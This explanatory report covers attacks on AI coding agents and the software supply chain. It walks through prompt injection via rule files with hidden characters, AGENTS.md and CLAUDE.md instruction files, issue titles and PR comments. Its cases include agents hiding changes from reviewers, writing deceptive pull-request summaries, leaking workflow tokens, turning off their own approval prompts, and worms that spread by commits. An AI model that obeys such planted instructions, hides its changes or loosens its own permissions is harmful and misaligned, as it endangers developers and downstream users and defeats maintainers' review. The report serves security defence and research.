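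Checking what the agent will read does not help much if the harmful request looks reasonable. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (Przymus, Happe and Cito, 2025) tested SWE-agent, an open-source agent that repairs bugs, with 51 deceptive bug reports. One report openly asked for the removal of a recent security fix in Django, a widely used web framework, saying that the fix was rejecting legitimate pages. A filter for malicious prompts passed the report, SWE-agent removed the fix, and neither Copilot's automated review nor the code scanner CodeQL flagged the result.

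Of the 51 reports, 90 percent led SWE-agent to write the kind of patch the attacker wanted. Some of the reports aimed only to waste reviewers' time, for instance by having the agent add a pointless file, so this figure is not a success rate for backdoors. It also comes from a single agent in 2025. The best filter on incoming reports blocked 47 percent of them. Checks on the finished patches worked in 58 percent of cases, often with a person's help. Przymus and colleagues automated the writing of such reports with a model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, so an attacker could send them to many projects at little cost, while each project would have to carefully review the ones it received.

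## Instruction files, build scripts and workflows as targets

The workflow that a hijacked Copilot committed in adnanthekhan's attack worked from a side branch, before anyone had merged it. A backdoor in Tidewell's booking page takes longer to work, because Tomasz has to approve it, Ana has to publish a release and the clubs have to install it. Even then, it has only the booking application's access to their servers. Other files in the same repository run sooner, on more machines or with wider permissions, so an attacker who can get only a few lines changed will usually gain more by targeting one of those files.

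### Four kinds of file with wide effects

Tidewell's build script runs whenever somebody builds the application. On Ana's laptop it runs with her permissions, so it can read her keys and alter her other projects. In the release workflow it can change the product after Tomasz has read the source. The SolarWinds and xz attackers exploited this stage. Many package managers also run a library's install script as soon as they download the library. Usually only the few people who maintain the build read such scripts closely, but a malicious one can affect every contributor and, through the release, every club.

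Coding agents routinely build projects and install packages, so a guardrail that looks for dangerous commands may not stop a malicious build or install. NVIDIA researchers found that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, blocked a command they had planted in a GitHub issue. But it installed a malicious Python package from a pull request, and the installation ran the package's hidden code.

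Dependency lists and lock files determine which outside code the next installation will download, though they usually contain no commands themselves. The downloaded code runs with the permissions of whoever installs it, and later inside the finished application. One changed line can bring in thousands of lines that never appear in the pull request. Programmers seldom read generated lock files, which is why Trail of Bits hid its backdoor behind one. Such a change affects every installation of Tidewell's libraries from the repository, including those run by the release workflow.

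A change to a CI workflow takes effect the next time an event triggers the workflow. The workflow runs on the host's machines with the workflow token and any secrets the project gives it, such as the key for publishing releases. Maintainers are more likely to read changes to workflows because the danger is well known. But a malicious workflow can publish a release or push further commits without running anything on a developer's computer. If the repository contains an action that other projects use, as tj-actions did, the damage spreads to their workflows too.

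The newest targets are the configuration files of code editors and agents. Some hold settings, such as the tasks an editor can run or the actions an agent may take without asking. Others are instruction files, which describe in ordinary prose the project conventions the agent should follow. Both take effect when a developer opens the project or starts a session, and the agent then acts with that developer's permissions. Everyone who uses the same tool on the project receives them, including people who work on forks.

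In *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, Waizman (2026) compares the instruction file AGENTS.md with build scripts and workflow definitions, and argues that security teams audit those older kinds of file but not AGENTS.md. Waizman works for a security company and cites no survey of what teams audit, but the claim is plausible because AGENTS.md looks like documentation.

### How an instruction file influences later sessions

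A malicious issue affects an agent only when the agent reads it, whereas every agent on the project loads the instruction file in every session, as guidance it should trust. A commit that changes one sentence in that file can therefore influence code that many people request over the following months.

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes an attack of this kind, which the security company Pillar Security named the Rules File Backdoor. The researchers made a rule file, Cursor's name for an instruction file, that appeared to contain only advice on writing web pages. It also contained instructions in characters that the screen did not display but the model could read. The hidden instructions presented a script from an attacker-controlled address as a security requirement and told the agent not to mention it to the developer. When the researchers asked Cursor's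 agent for a simple web page, the page it wrote loaded the script, and its reply did not mention the script. Pillar also demonstrated the attack on GitHub Copilot.

An attacker can plant such a file without write access to a project, because developers copy rule files from forums, public collections and project templates. Karliner found that the hidden characters were also invisible on GitHub's pull request approval page, so maintainers of a public collection could accept a malicious file without seeing the instructions. An instruction file in an unmerged pull request can also reach an agent that works on that branch.

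The script was visible in the finished page, and a developer who read the code could have noticed it. A subtler instruction might make an agent use weak encryption or leave out checks on users' input. The resulting flaws would be spread over many commits, each under the name of the developer who asked for the work. Removing the bad instruction would stop new flaws but leave the old ones in place, so Tidewell's maintainers would have to re-examine everything agents had written since the file changed.

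Cursor told Pillar in March 2025 that the risk was the users' responsibility, and kept to that view after Pillar sent a further demonstration. GitHub answered that users are responsible for reviewing what Copilot suggests, but on 1 May it began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden text of this kind. The warning helps reviewers who open the file there, but not developers who copy a rule file from a forum straight into their editor. It also doesn't appear if the attacker writes the instruction in visible text.

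### AIShellJack: 314 malicious instructions in rule files

Pillar showed that the attack could work but did not measure how often it did. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested visible instructions with a framework they call AIShellJack. They took five rule files from a popular public collection and paired each with a real open-source project. They then wrote 314 malicious instructions and added them to the rule files one at a time. The instructions covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In each test, a script opened the project in Cursor or in VS Code with Copilot, asked the assistant to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does) and recorded the commands the assistant ran.

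Success rates varied with both the model and the coding tool running it. On one TypeScript project, the attacks succeeded 41.1 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in Copilot and 76.8 percent of the time against the same model in Cursor. The rate was 83.4 percent against Cursor in the mode that chooses a model automatically. Across the five projects, the rate for that mode ranged from 66.9 to 84.1 percent.

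Success rates also varied by type of attack. In Cursor's automatic mode, the average ranged from 55.6 percent for sending data out of the machine to 93.3 percent for gaining initial access, though only three of the 314 instructions were of that last type. The 56 instructions to explore the system succeeded 91.1 percent of the time.

These figures describe mid-2025 tools in a permissive setup. The researchers let both editors run every command without asking, which some developers do for convenience, and ran each test only once. They counted an attack as successful if the assistant ran the intended command, even if the command didn't achieve its aim. In a sample they checked by hand, 89.6 percent of the successful attacks had carried out the whole action. A follow-up article, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reports results from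 the same versions of Cursor and Copilot, so it doesn't show how newer versions would perform.

In a smaller test with 20 of the attacks, the developer's request made little difference. Fifteen attacks succeeded when the request mentioned the rule file, and 18 or 19 succeeded with each of four other requests, including one that only asked for a new README. Cursor found and followed the rules by itself. The attacker's wording mattered far more, since at most one of the 20 attacks worked without a phrase that made the action compulsory. Liu and colleagues suggest that the editors may have had built-in checks against suspicious instructions. If so, the right framing was enough to get past them.

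Most of these attacks targeted the developer's machine, but one variant targeted the code. The researchers told Cursor to write the malicious commands into a Python source file and then run it. In 277 of 314 runs (88 percent), the file contained code that matched the attack. Even an assistant that is not allowed to use the terminal could write such a file and leave the developer to run it. The experiment did not include a commit or a reviewer, so it does not show how much of this code would have reached a shared branch.

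### The greeting that Codex did not change

In these tests the malicious instruction was in the project before the session began. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a demonstration in which the instruction file appeared during the session. The company's red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, wrote a small program that printed a greeting and used a malicious library the team had also written. A developer then asked OpenAI's Codex to change the greeting, which it did in a fresh, isolated environment without internet access.

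When the library ran during the task, it checked whether it was in a Codex environment. On an ordinary developer's machine it would have done nothing unusual, but in Codex it wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions to add a five-minute pause to the start of the program, ignore the user's request and describe the pull request as if it contained the requested work. Codex complied. It also followed an instruction to leave a code comment asking any AI that summarised the change not to mention the pause, and the pull request summary did not mention it.

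A person who read the code would have had a good chance of catching this. The altered program that NVIDIA published still has the old greeting, so the pull request did not do what its description said. The pause and the comment were also visible, on adjacent lines. A more careful attacker would have let Codex do the requested work as well. But the instruction file was not part of the recorded changes, so a reviewer who noticed the pause would not have seen why Codex had added it.

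NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked what the attack could do that an ordinary compromised dependency could not, and whether the change was visible in the diff (the line-by-line view of a change). NVIDIA answered that an attacker could use the agent to adapt the attack to its surroundings, and that manual review of diffs has limits. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because the attacker must already be able to run code in the project.

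OpenAI is right about the damage in the demonstration. The library could have stalled every program that called it by pausing inside its own function, without Codex. It could also have edited the program's source file directly, since it could write AGENTS.md in the same folder. Codex might then have included the edit in its pull request, or it might have noticed a change it had not made and reported it. Comparing an edit made by the library with one made by Codex would be the most direct test of what the agent adds, but NVIDIA did not do this.

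A hijacked agent probably adds two things to what a malicious library can do alone. First, it can fit a malicious change to the project and give it an innocent description, whereas a library's author cannot know the code of every project that will use it. Second, the change remains after the library is removed. When npm removed the malicious package behind the event-stream attack, new installations were safe. If an agent had copied the backdoor into Tidewell's own source, removing the package would not have helped Tidewell, and the commit history would have attributed the backdoor to the agent and the person who gave it the task. A library could also make a lasting change by editing the source directly, but only if somebody committed the edit.

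OpenAI's reply also depends on the attacker already having malicious code in the project, but an attacker can get an instruction file into a project without malicious code. Pillar's attack needed only a developer who copied a rule file, and AIShellJack needed only text. Waizman adds that a less privileged agent that reads untrusted text could write the file, and a more privileged one could load it later. In his test, an instruction in AGENTS.md made Codex copy a file of cloud credentials before it answered an unrelated greeting. He ran Codex in the mode meant for unattended automation, which doesn't ask for approval but has no network access by default, so the copy stayed on the machine. Codex now refuses that instruction, but Waizman doubts that the fix covers disguised versions.

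OpenAI's reasoning therefore holds for the case NVIDIA reported, but it is a poor reason to leave instruction files unguarded in general.

### Agents that can edit their own permissions

An instruction file can influence what a model tries to do, but it can't change what the program around the model permits. Anthropic makes this distinction for its coding agent, Claude Code, in which the program enforces the permission rules. However, those rules come from settings files, and some of those files are in the project folder, where the agent works.

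In 2025, Copilot's agent in VS Code could create and change project files without approval, and it saved each edit to disk immediately. One line in the project's editor settings turned off all of its approval requests. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* shows how an attacker could combine the two. Text planted in a source file, web page or issue made Copilot add that line, and the next planted instruction then ran a command on the developer's machine without approval. The demonstration opened the calculator, a traditional harmless way to prove that an attacker can run commands. A later one connected the machine to a server that could control it remotely.

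The approval prompt would have let the developer stop the command, but the agent, whose job included editing files, could remove the prompt by editing one. Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and two other researchers found it independently. Microsoft fixed it in August. According to Maloyan and Namiot, the user must now take an explicit step to turn on automatic approval.

Other vendors have restricted such edits too. Anthropic states that Claude Code never automatically approves changes to protected locations, except in a mode that bypasses permission prompts and in planning sessions where that mode is available. These locations include the folders for Claude Code's own settings, Git's internal files and VS Code's settings. According to OpenAI, Codex's default sandbox (a restricted environment enforced from outside the model) lets it write to the project but not to Git's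 internal files or the folder named for agents. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes a coding tool with a broader list. By default, the tool asks before the agent edits editor settings, lock files and some build files, but approves most other edits automatically.

The models' own judgement provides some of the protection. *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, March 2026) found that Claude Code and Codex had become much more likely to refuse an obviously malicious request to weaken their own settings, although a recent earlier version of Codex had still complied. Kaplan considers refusals useful but fragile, because better wording may overcome them, and regards a ban on writing to the settings as more durable. Such bans tend to cover only an agent's own files. Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* shows that when developers use several agents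 on one project, one may still be able to loosen another's restrictions. Microsoft did not consider this problem severe enough to fix immediately.

Asking the user also fails if the question comes too late. Liu and colleagues list a flaw that let a malicious project configuration file run code before Claude Code asked the developer whether she trusted the project. She didn't have to type a request or approve anything. In versions of Cursor before 2.3, some commands could bypass the list of permitted commands even when it was empty. These were bugs in particular versions, and a careful user could not have prevented them.

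Confirmations are still worth keeping where they work. The Stack reports that GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tested attacks on Copilot in VS Code and could reliably trick even Claude Sonnet 4, the model that resisted best. He thinks better models may eventually allow fewer confirmations, but for now people need to watch what the model does.

An organisation can also put the most important settings out of the agent's reach. Both Claude Code and Codex accept managed settings, which an administrator stores outside the project and which project files cannot override. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a rule of this kind that requires the company's own Codex agents to stay inside their sandbox. Kaplan points out that an administrator has to set up these rules separately for each agent, and that neither product is fully locked down by default.

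### Matching the safeguard to the file

The files in this section are few and most have predictable names, which helps defenders. Tidewell's maintainers can require a special check for changes to the lock file and the workflows, though not for every change to the booking code. The right check depends on what makes the file dangerous. A person can judge a new line in a workflow, but a program is better at comparing hundreds of download addresses in a lock file. An agent rarely needs to change its own permissions, so banning such changes would rarely interfere with its work. It does need to run builds, so the practical remedy for build scripts is to limit what a malicious one could reach.

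Instruction files are harder to protect, because developers often want an agent to update them. Karliner recommends reviewing them as strictly as executable code and scanning them for hidden characters. These checks would have exposed Pillar's file, but not the one in NVIDIA's demonstration, which was created during the task and never reached a reviewer. NVIDIA therefore also suggests restricting which programs can write to such files and raising an alert when one changes unexpectedly.

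| File type | When it takes effect | Safeguard that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Build and install scripts | When someone builds the project or installs a package | Run builds in an isolated environment without credentials; ask before the agent edits the scripts |
| Dependency lists and lock files | At the next installation | Ask before edits; automatically check package names, versions and download addresses |
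| CI workflow definitions | At the next event that triggers the workflow | Require a maintainer's review; give the workflow only the permissions and secrets it needs |
| Editor settings and tasks | When the editor loads the settings or runs a task | Make them read-only for the agent |
| Agent permission settings | When the agent loads them, sometimes in the middle of a session | Keep them outside the project, in managed settings that project files cannot override |
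| Agent instruction files | Usually at the start of every session | Review them like code, scan for hidden characters and raise an alert on unexpected changes |

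## Agents in automated workflows, December 2025 to June 2026

Nearly all the attacks of 2025 needed a person to start the agent, but an agent in a CI workflow can start automatically. For example, if maintainers add a triage agent to a workflow that runs on every new issue, a stranger can start the agent at any time by filing an issue, and can file another if the first attempt fails.

Microsoft (2026) notes that GitHub designed its workflows for deterministic jobs such as running tests and deploying builds. Tidewell's test job runs the same commands regardless of what a bug report contains, but the triage agent chooses its commands after reading the report. The agent runs on a machine that holds the workflow token, a key for the model provider's service and sometimes other secrets.

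Most of the attacks that researchers disclosed in this period steal a credential rather than make the agent commit code, and the danger to the codebase depends on which credential is stolen. An attacker with the model provider's key can run up Tidewell's bill, but needs a write token or a publishing key to change its code or releases.

### Issue text in Google's triage prompt

*PromptPwnd* (Daelman, December 2025) described a pattern that the security company Aikido had found in GitHub and GitLab workflows. Projects were pasting issues, pull requests or commit messages into an agent's prompt and giving the same agent privileged credentials and tools. Aikido's main example was the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, where a Gemini model triaged new issues.

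As a standard precaution, that workflow passed each issue's title and body through environment variables so that the shell would not execute them as commands. The model still received the text and could follow instructions in it. It had only four commands, for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues, but an agent that can read secrets and edit a public issue can publish the secrets there. Aikido disguised its planted text as an additional project instruction, and the agent copied the Gemini key and the workflow token into the body of the issue.

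The token could write to issues and pull requests. Aikido demonstrated only the leak, in a private copy of the repository with test credentials, and did not show a change to Google's code. Google fixed the workflow within four days. Daelman says the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, but only collaborators could trigger some of the vulnerable workflows.

By default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions run only for people with write access to the repository. One setting in Anthropic's action opens it to everybody, and Daelman found that an attacker could then almost always extract a privileged workflow token. In OpenAI's action, a project also has to weaken a second setting. Projects are most likely to open the action to everybody for issue triage, because strangers file many of the issues that need sorting.

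### A permission check that accepted every bot

Projects that kept the default were also vulnerable. On 12 January 2026 a researcher at GMO Flatt Security reported a way around the write-access check in Claude Code Action, and *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) later gave the details. The action accepted any GitHub App without checking its permissions, presumably because administrators install such apps deliberately. But anyone can create an app, and an app can open issues on any public repository, even if it isn't installed there. One of the action's two modes also checked that a human had triggered the run, but this check was missing from the mode that projects use to run a prepared prompt automatically.

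Anthropic's Claude Code repository had a triage agent of this kind. RyotaK wrote an issue that looked like an error message from the tool that fetches issues. Claude tried to recover from the supposed error by following the instructions in the issue. It read the secrets in its process's environment and wrote them into the issue.

The most valuable of these secrets let the holder prove to Anthropic's server that a request came from that workflow. The server then issues a Claude app token that can, by default, change code and workflow files. An attacker who stole these secrets could get that token from their own computer, so restricting the workflow's own token would not have protected the repository.

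The action's own repository ran a similar workflow. An attacker who changed the code there could have reached every project that used the action, as an attacker did with tj-actions in 2025. RyotaK shows a test commit made through the flaw but describes spread to other projects only as a possibility. Anthropic closed the bypass on 16 January.

The next day RyotaK reported a second problem, in the example triage workflow that Anthropic offered for others to copy. Anyone could trigger the workflow, and its token could write only to issues. An attacker could make Claude include that token in the run's public summary, then wait until a maintainer wrote an issue asking Claude for help. The attacker could use the token to edit that issue before a second, more privileged workflow read it. The second workflow trusted the text because a maintainer had created the issue. The same gap between approval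 and reading had affected Copilot in 2025, and it again led to full write access.

Anthropic turned off the public summaries by default, removed secrets from the environment of commands that Claude Code starts, and made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger. RyotaK kept finding bypasses, and Anthropic kept making repairs until April. The article appeared on 1 June. In the same month, Microsoft described another flaw in the action that might let an attacker who had influenced the agent direct its file-reading tool to sensitive files on the workflow's machine.

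### From an issue title to Cline's release job

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install in their editors or run from the command line. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a triage workflow based on Claude Code Action. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) showed how a stranger could use this workflow to take over Cline's releases. Adnan Khan had also reported the Copilot flaw of May 2025, under the name adnanthekhan.

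The triage job's workflow token let it read the repository and write to issues but not push code, and the job held none of the keys for publishing releases. However, the maintainers had opened the job to every GitHub user and given Claude a shell, so a hijacked agent could run any program on the job's machine.

The workflow put the title of each new issue straight into Claude's prompt. In a copy of the repository, Khan wrote a title that presented installing a certain package as a necessary first step. The package came from a fork he controlled. Installing it immediately ran its install script, which carried out the attack, so Claude had no chance to inspect the script first. Claude Opus 4.5 complied in every attempt.

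An attacker could use the cache to get from this job to the release job. Downloading hundreds of libraries for every run is slow, so a workflow can save the folder of downloaded libraries for later runs to restore. GitHub stores each saved folder under a key. Cline's key combined the operating system with a fingerprint of the lock file, so a run would reuse the folder only if the list of libraries had not changed. Willison (2026) notes that the triage and nightly release jobs used the same key. The attack did not depend on the shared key, since any workflow running on a repository's default branch can write to that branch's cache under any key.

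Jobs can't overwrite cached entries. A job with the right permission can delete them, but Cline's triage job didn't have it. Khan got around this by using GitHub's storage limit. Since 20 November 2025, GitHub has removed entries as soon as a repository's cache exceeds 10 gigabytes, instead of once every 24 hours, starting with the least recently used. An attacker in the triage job could fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the genuine folders, then save their own under the same keys, within a few minutes.

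At about 02:00 UTC, the nightly release job would restore the attacker's folder and run code from it. The lock file would still match and nobody would have committed anything, so reviewing the source would not have helped, as in the SolarWinds attack. This time the attacker's code would also run in a job that held the publishing keys.

Those keys were meant for nightly test versions, but they worked for production releases too. The two marketplaces for editor extensions, Microsoft's and OpenVSX, issue keys that cover a publisher rather than a single extension, and Cline published both versions under one identity. On npm, the key covered one package, which Cline used for both versions of its command-line tool. Cline's production release workflow required a maintainer's approval, but someone with these keys could publish directly without running it.

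Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach Cline three more times. He got no substantive answer and published his findings on 9 February. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. It also stopped using the cache in release jobs and began replacing its keys.

### How firmly the evidence links the flaw to cline 2.3.0

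Cline deleted the wrong npm key. Its staff checked a management page that showed no active keys, but the exposed key was not listed there and still worked. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

The new version differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added install script, which put OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., revoked the right key and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated. By then, 2.3.0 had been available for about eight hours and downloaded roughly 4,000 times. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* treats that number as a count of computers, which is probably too high because automated systems and repeated installations add to download counts. Cline says it found no unauthorised commits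 in its source repository and no unauthorised versions of its editor extensions.

Sources disagree about how certain it is that the attacker used the triage agent. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states it as fact, while the AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* says an unknown actor "reportedly" did so. Khan writes that the publisher was "presumably" someone who had exploited the same flaw. Rizwan explains how the flaw could have exposed the key but offers no record of the theft.

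Good circumstantial evidence suggests that someone stole the key through the nightly job. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly runs failed in an unusual way, which Khan recognised as a sign of Cacheract, a tool he had released to demonstrate cache attacks. The job that published to npm failed in the same way. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold working keys for npm and OpenVSX. A week later somebody used the npm key that Cline had meant to revoke.

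There is less evidence about how the attacker got into the cache. Khan calls the triage workflow the most obvious route but does not claim to know. Neither he nor Rizwan identifies a malicious issue, or a run in which Claude obeyed one. The failures began before Khan published his findings, so whoever caused them must have learned of the weakness elsewhere. grith thinks the attacker found the demonstration in Khan's test repository. Another possible source is Aikido's December article, which named the dangerous setting.

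Somebody therefore likely poisoned the cache and stole the key. Hijacking the triage agent was probably the first step, though this is unproven. If it was the first step, this is a real-world case of text from a stranger leading to an altered release. The harm was small because whoever published the release chose a harmless payload, but they could have used the same key to publish a backdoor.

### An AI attacker and the agents that refused it

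Ten days after the cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking workflows in popular projects. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Boost Security's *MegaGame10418* dates the main activity to 27 and 28 February and finds that the attacker used OpenClaw to select and attack targets. Robinson (2026) warned open-source projects about the campaign on 1 March in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*.

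In the campaign described in *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), the agent was the attacker and had not been hijacked. It succeeded because of ordinary mistakes in the projects' workflows. Some projects ran code from a stranger's pull request with the project's own permissions, and others inserted a branch name or file name into a shell command without making it safe first. *hackerbot-claw* covers seven targets and reports that the attacker's code ran on at least four of them in one passage and at least six in another.

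The attacker needed six attempts over 18 hours to steal a workflow token that could change code and merge pull requests in awesome-go, a widely read list of Go software. The worst damage was to Trivy, Aqua Security's vulnerability scanner. The attacker stole a personal access key and used it 19 minutes later to push a commit to the repository without a pull request. Aqua reported that the attacker also made the repository private, deleted years of releases and uploaded a suspicious version of Trivy's editor extension to OpenVSX. Aqua removed the vulnerable workflow and revoked the key used to publish the extension.

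The account tried to hijack agents in two organisations and failed in both. In ambient-code/platform, it opened a pull request that replaced the project's CLAUDE.md file with instructions to deface the README, push the change and post a false approval. The review workflow loaded the replacement as project guidance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the attack and warned the maintainers, and it did so again when a second pull request presented the instructions as review guidelines. The workflow's token allowed code changes, but the agent was permitted only commands for viewing the contribution and commenting, so it could not have pushed the change with those commands even if it had followed the instructions.

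The other attempt was against Datadog, a monitoring company. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes two issues that the account filed to take over a triage agent. In one, it asked the agent to label every open issue. In the other, it asked the agent to add a name to CODEOWNERS, a file that determines who reviews changes to each part of a project. The name was not a valid user, so the edit would have achieved nothing, but a better-informed attacker could have used such an edit to weaken review. Claude refused both requests. According to Datadog, even a successful hijack could not have put code into the repository.

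The attacker achieved more at Datadog through an ordinary flaw than through the planted instructions. In another repository, he hid a command in a file name, and a workflow executed it. This let him push a harmless commit to a new branch, but organisation-wide rules protected the main branch and release tags. Datadog merged a fix the same day.

### Keys that left through comments

In April 2026 security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed an attack he called Comment and Control, which he had found with help from researchers at Johns Hopkins University. It worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The name comes from "command and control," the term for a server that attackers use to direct infected machines. GitHub's own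 pages carried both Guan's instructions and the stolen data, so he didn't need such a server.

Digital Today reports that a crafted pull request title could make the Claude agent execute commands and expose credentials in its security report or the workflow's log. Guan targeted the Gemini agent through an issue's title and comments, and the agent publicly posted its Google API key. Google paid a $1,337 bounty for the report.

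In a text that ThreatCluster reposted, Guan describes three protections GitHub had given Copilot beyond the model's own judgement. One withheld secrets from the agent's environment, one scanned its output for secrets, and one restricted its network connections. Guan got past all three. VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* mentions a git commit as one way to send out the stolen secrets. Such a commit leaks data without adding a backdoor to the project. These demonstrations, like Aikido's test on Gemini CLI, ended with exposed credentials.

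### GitInject: a contributor who instructs the reviewer

These researchers all attacked particular workflows, each with its own settings. In June 2026, Isbarov and colleagues made the attacks comparable with GitInject, a program that tests agents on GitHub's real infrastructure. For each run, it creates a disposable repository, installs a real workflow and submits the malicious issue or pull request. Once the agent finishes, GitInject checks the result and deletes the repository. Where possible, it determines whether the attack succeeded from the state of the repository, such as whether a secret appears in a comment. The researchers used a language model to assess whether an agent's review had missed a planted flaw, and checked those assessments by hand.

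Researchers tried eleven attack scenarios against five workflows built on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, with five runs each. Five scenarios targeted credentials, four targeted a reviewing agent's verdict, one tried to list the owner's private repositories, and one tried to run up the model bill. At least one attack worked against every provider's agent, but this is weaker evidence about code security than it sounds, because the two attacks that worked on Cline exposed a list of private repositories and wasted money. The first of those two was tested with GPT-4o mini, an old and small model.

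The most important result is that an outside contributor can write part of the instructions for the agent that reviews his pull request, by adding or changing an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md. When the pull request arrives, the workflow copies the proposed version of the project, including that file, onto its machine. Before the review begins, the agent's program loads the file as guidance from the project's owner, although no maintainer has accepted it. GitHub's usual protection keeps an outsider's code from running with the project's privileges, but it doesn't stop a privileged agent from following an outsider's written instructions.

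In one test, the pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw in how it compared secret tokens, which could help an attacker guess them. An added CLAUDE.md file instructed Claude, the reviewer, to leave such comparisons alone because another team checked them. Claude followed the instruction, reported only minor problems and described the token handling as appropriate. Without the file, it found the flaw. The attack depends on a maintainer relying on the review when deciding whether to merge, and it requires no stolen credential or forbidden command.

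Other instruction files made agents publish the workflow token, which a standard step in many workflows leaves on the machine's disk. An attacker would have to use the token before the job ended. A file for Gemini also exposed the Google API key. For that test, the researchers had to replace the workflow's default trigger with a riskier one, because under the default GitHub withholds a project's secrets from pull requests that come from forks.

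The same requests usually failed when the researchers put them in the text of the pull request or issue. These are the numbers of attacks that worked on each model, leaving out the one that wastes money:

| Model | Through pull request or issue text | Through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
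| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Rewording the attacks made no difference in a smaller test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed all ten paraphrases of each instruction file but none of those in a pull request's text. Both instruction-file attacks tried on GitLab and Hugging Face also worked there in all five runs.

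Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both kinds of attack, so a better model can help. But only two instruction-file attacks were tested, and an attack that fails five times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 43 percent. The refusal at ambient-code is hard to compare with these results because the model and the wording both differed. The hackerbot-claw account openly asked for vandalism, whereas GitInject's file contained a restriction that a real project might have written. The researchers also tested several countermeasures, some of which stopped token theft but did not prevent manipulated reviews.

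### Why simulations missed attacks that worked

Researchers often test agents in simulations, which are cheaper than live systems and can do no damage. The agent calls its tools as usual, but a test program returns prepared output. Isbarov and colleagues ran the same attacks in three such benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, and compared the outcomes with live results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task. Fourteen of the combinations worked on GitHub. AgentDojo missed ten of them (71 percent), and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all fourteen.

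In many of these cases, the simulated agent obeyed the attacker and ran the command that would have revealed the workflow token. The simulated machine had no token on its disk, so the command returned nothing and the benchmark recorded a failed attack. On GitHub's machine, the same command returned a working credential. Whether the model follows planted instructions and what the machine contains both affect the outcome, but these simulations represented only the model's behavior.

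AgentDojo also predicted success for eight of the 55 combinations that failed live, because it did not reproduce the sandbox and network limits that had blocked them. InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched the live results more often, at 80 percent against AgentDojo's 74, but only because most attacks failed and these two benchmarks predicted that every attack would fail. The exact percentages are not very reliable, since the 69 combinations came from only ten attack tasks. The benchmarks' designers also did not intend them to model CI workflows.

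One attack that Isbarov and colleagues left out of their main results came closest to altering a release. A pull request contained a failing test whose error message included instructions. An agent that repairs failed builds read the message in the log, wrote new code with a security flaw and moved the version 1.0.0 tag to the resulting commit, which nobody had reviewed. The tj-actions attacker had moved that project's tags in a similar way. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. It failed from a stranger's fork because GitHub leaves out information about forks that the workflow needed to start.

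## Instructions and worms that spread through commits, August 2025 to August 2026

An attacker who used the route Khan found at Cline would have reached only Cline's users. A worm would spread further, because it copies itself from each machine it reaches to others. It can easily spread between developers through repositories. If Ana's hijacked agent commits the text or program that hijacked it, Tomasz gets a copy the next time he updates his files, and so does anyone else who downloads the project.

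Between August 2025 and August 2026, researchers built worms made of text instructions, which spread only if each new agent obeyed them. A model that refused every planted instruction would have stopped these worms, but it would have barely slowed Miasma, ordinary malware that attackers released on GitHub in June 2026. Miasma stole credentials, used them to push commits, and left configuration files that made coding tools run it on the next developer's machine.

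### AgentHopper, one text for four agents

In August 2025, Johann Rehberger published a series of posts about flaws in AI tools on his security blog, Embrace The Red. The last post, *AgentHopper*, combines four of these flaws into a worm.

The cycle begins when a developer's agent reads a file that contains the planted text. The agent downloads and runs a program that looks for Git repositories on the machine, inserts the text at the top of a source file in each, commits the change and force-pushes it to GitHub. (A force push overwrites the server's copy of a branch, even if that discards other people's commits.) When another developer pulls the new version and her agent reads the text, the cycle repeats on her machine.

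Because the second developer may well use a different agent, Rehberger wrote conditional instructions, with different actions for Copilot, Kiro and other agents. An agent can choose between them because its own prompt usually identifies the product.

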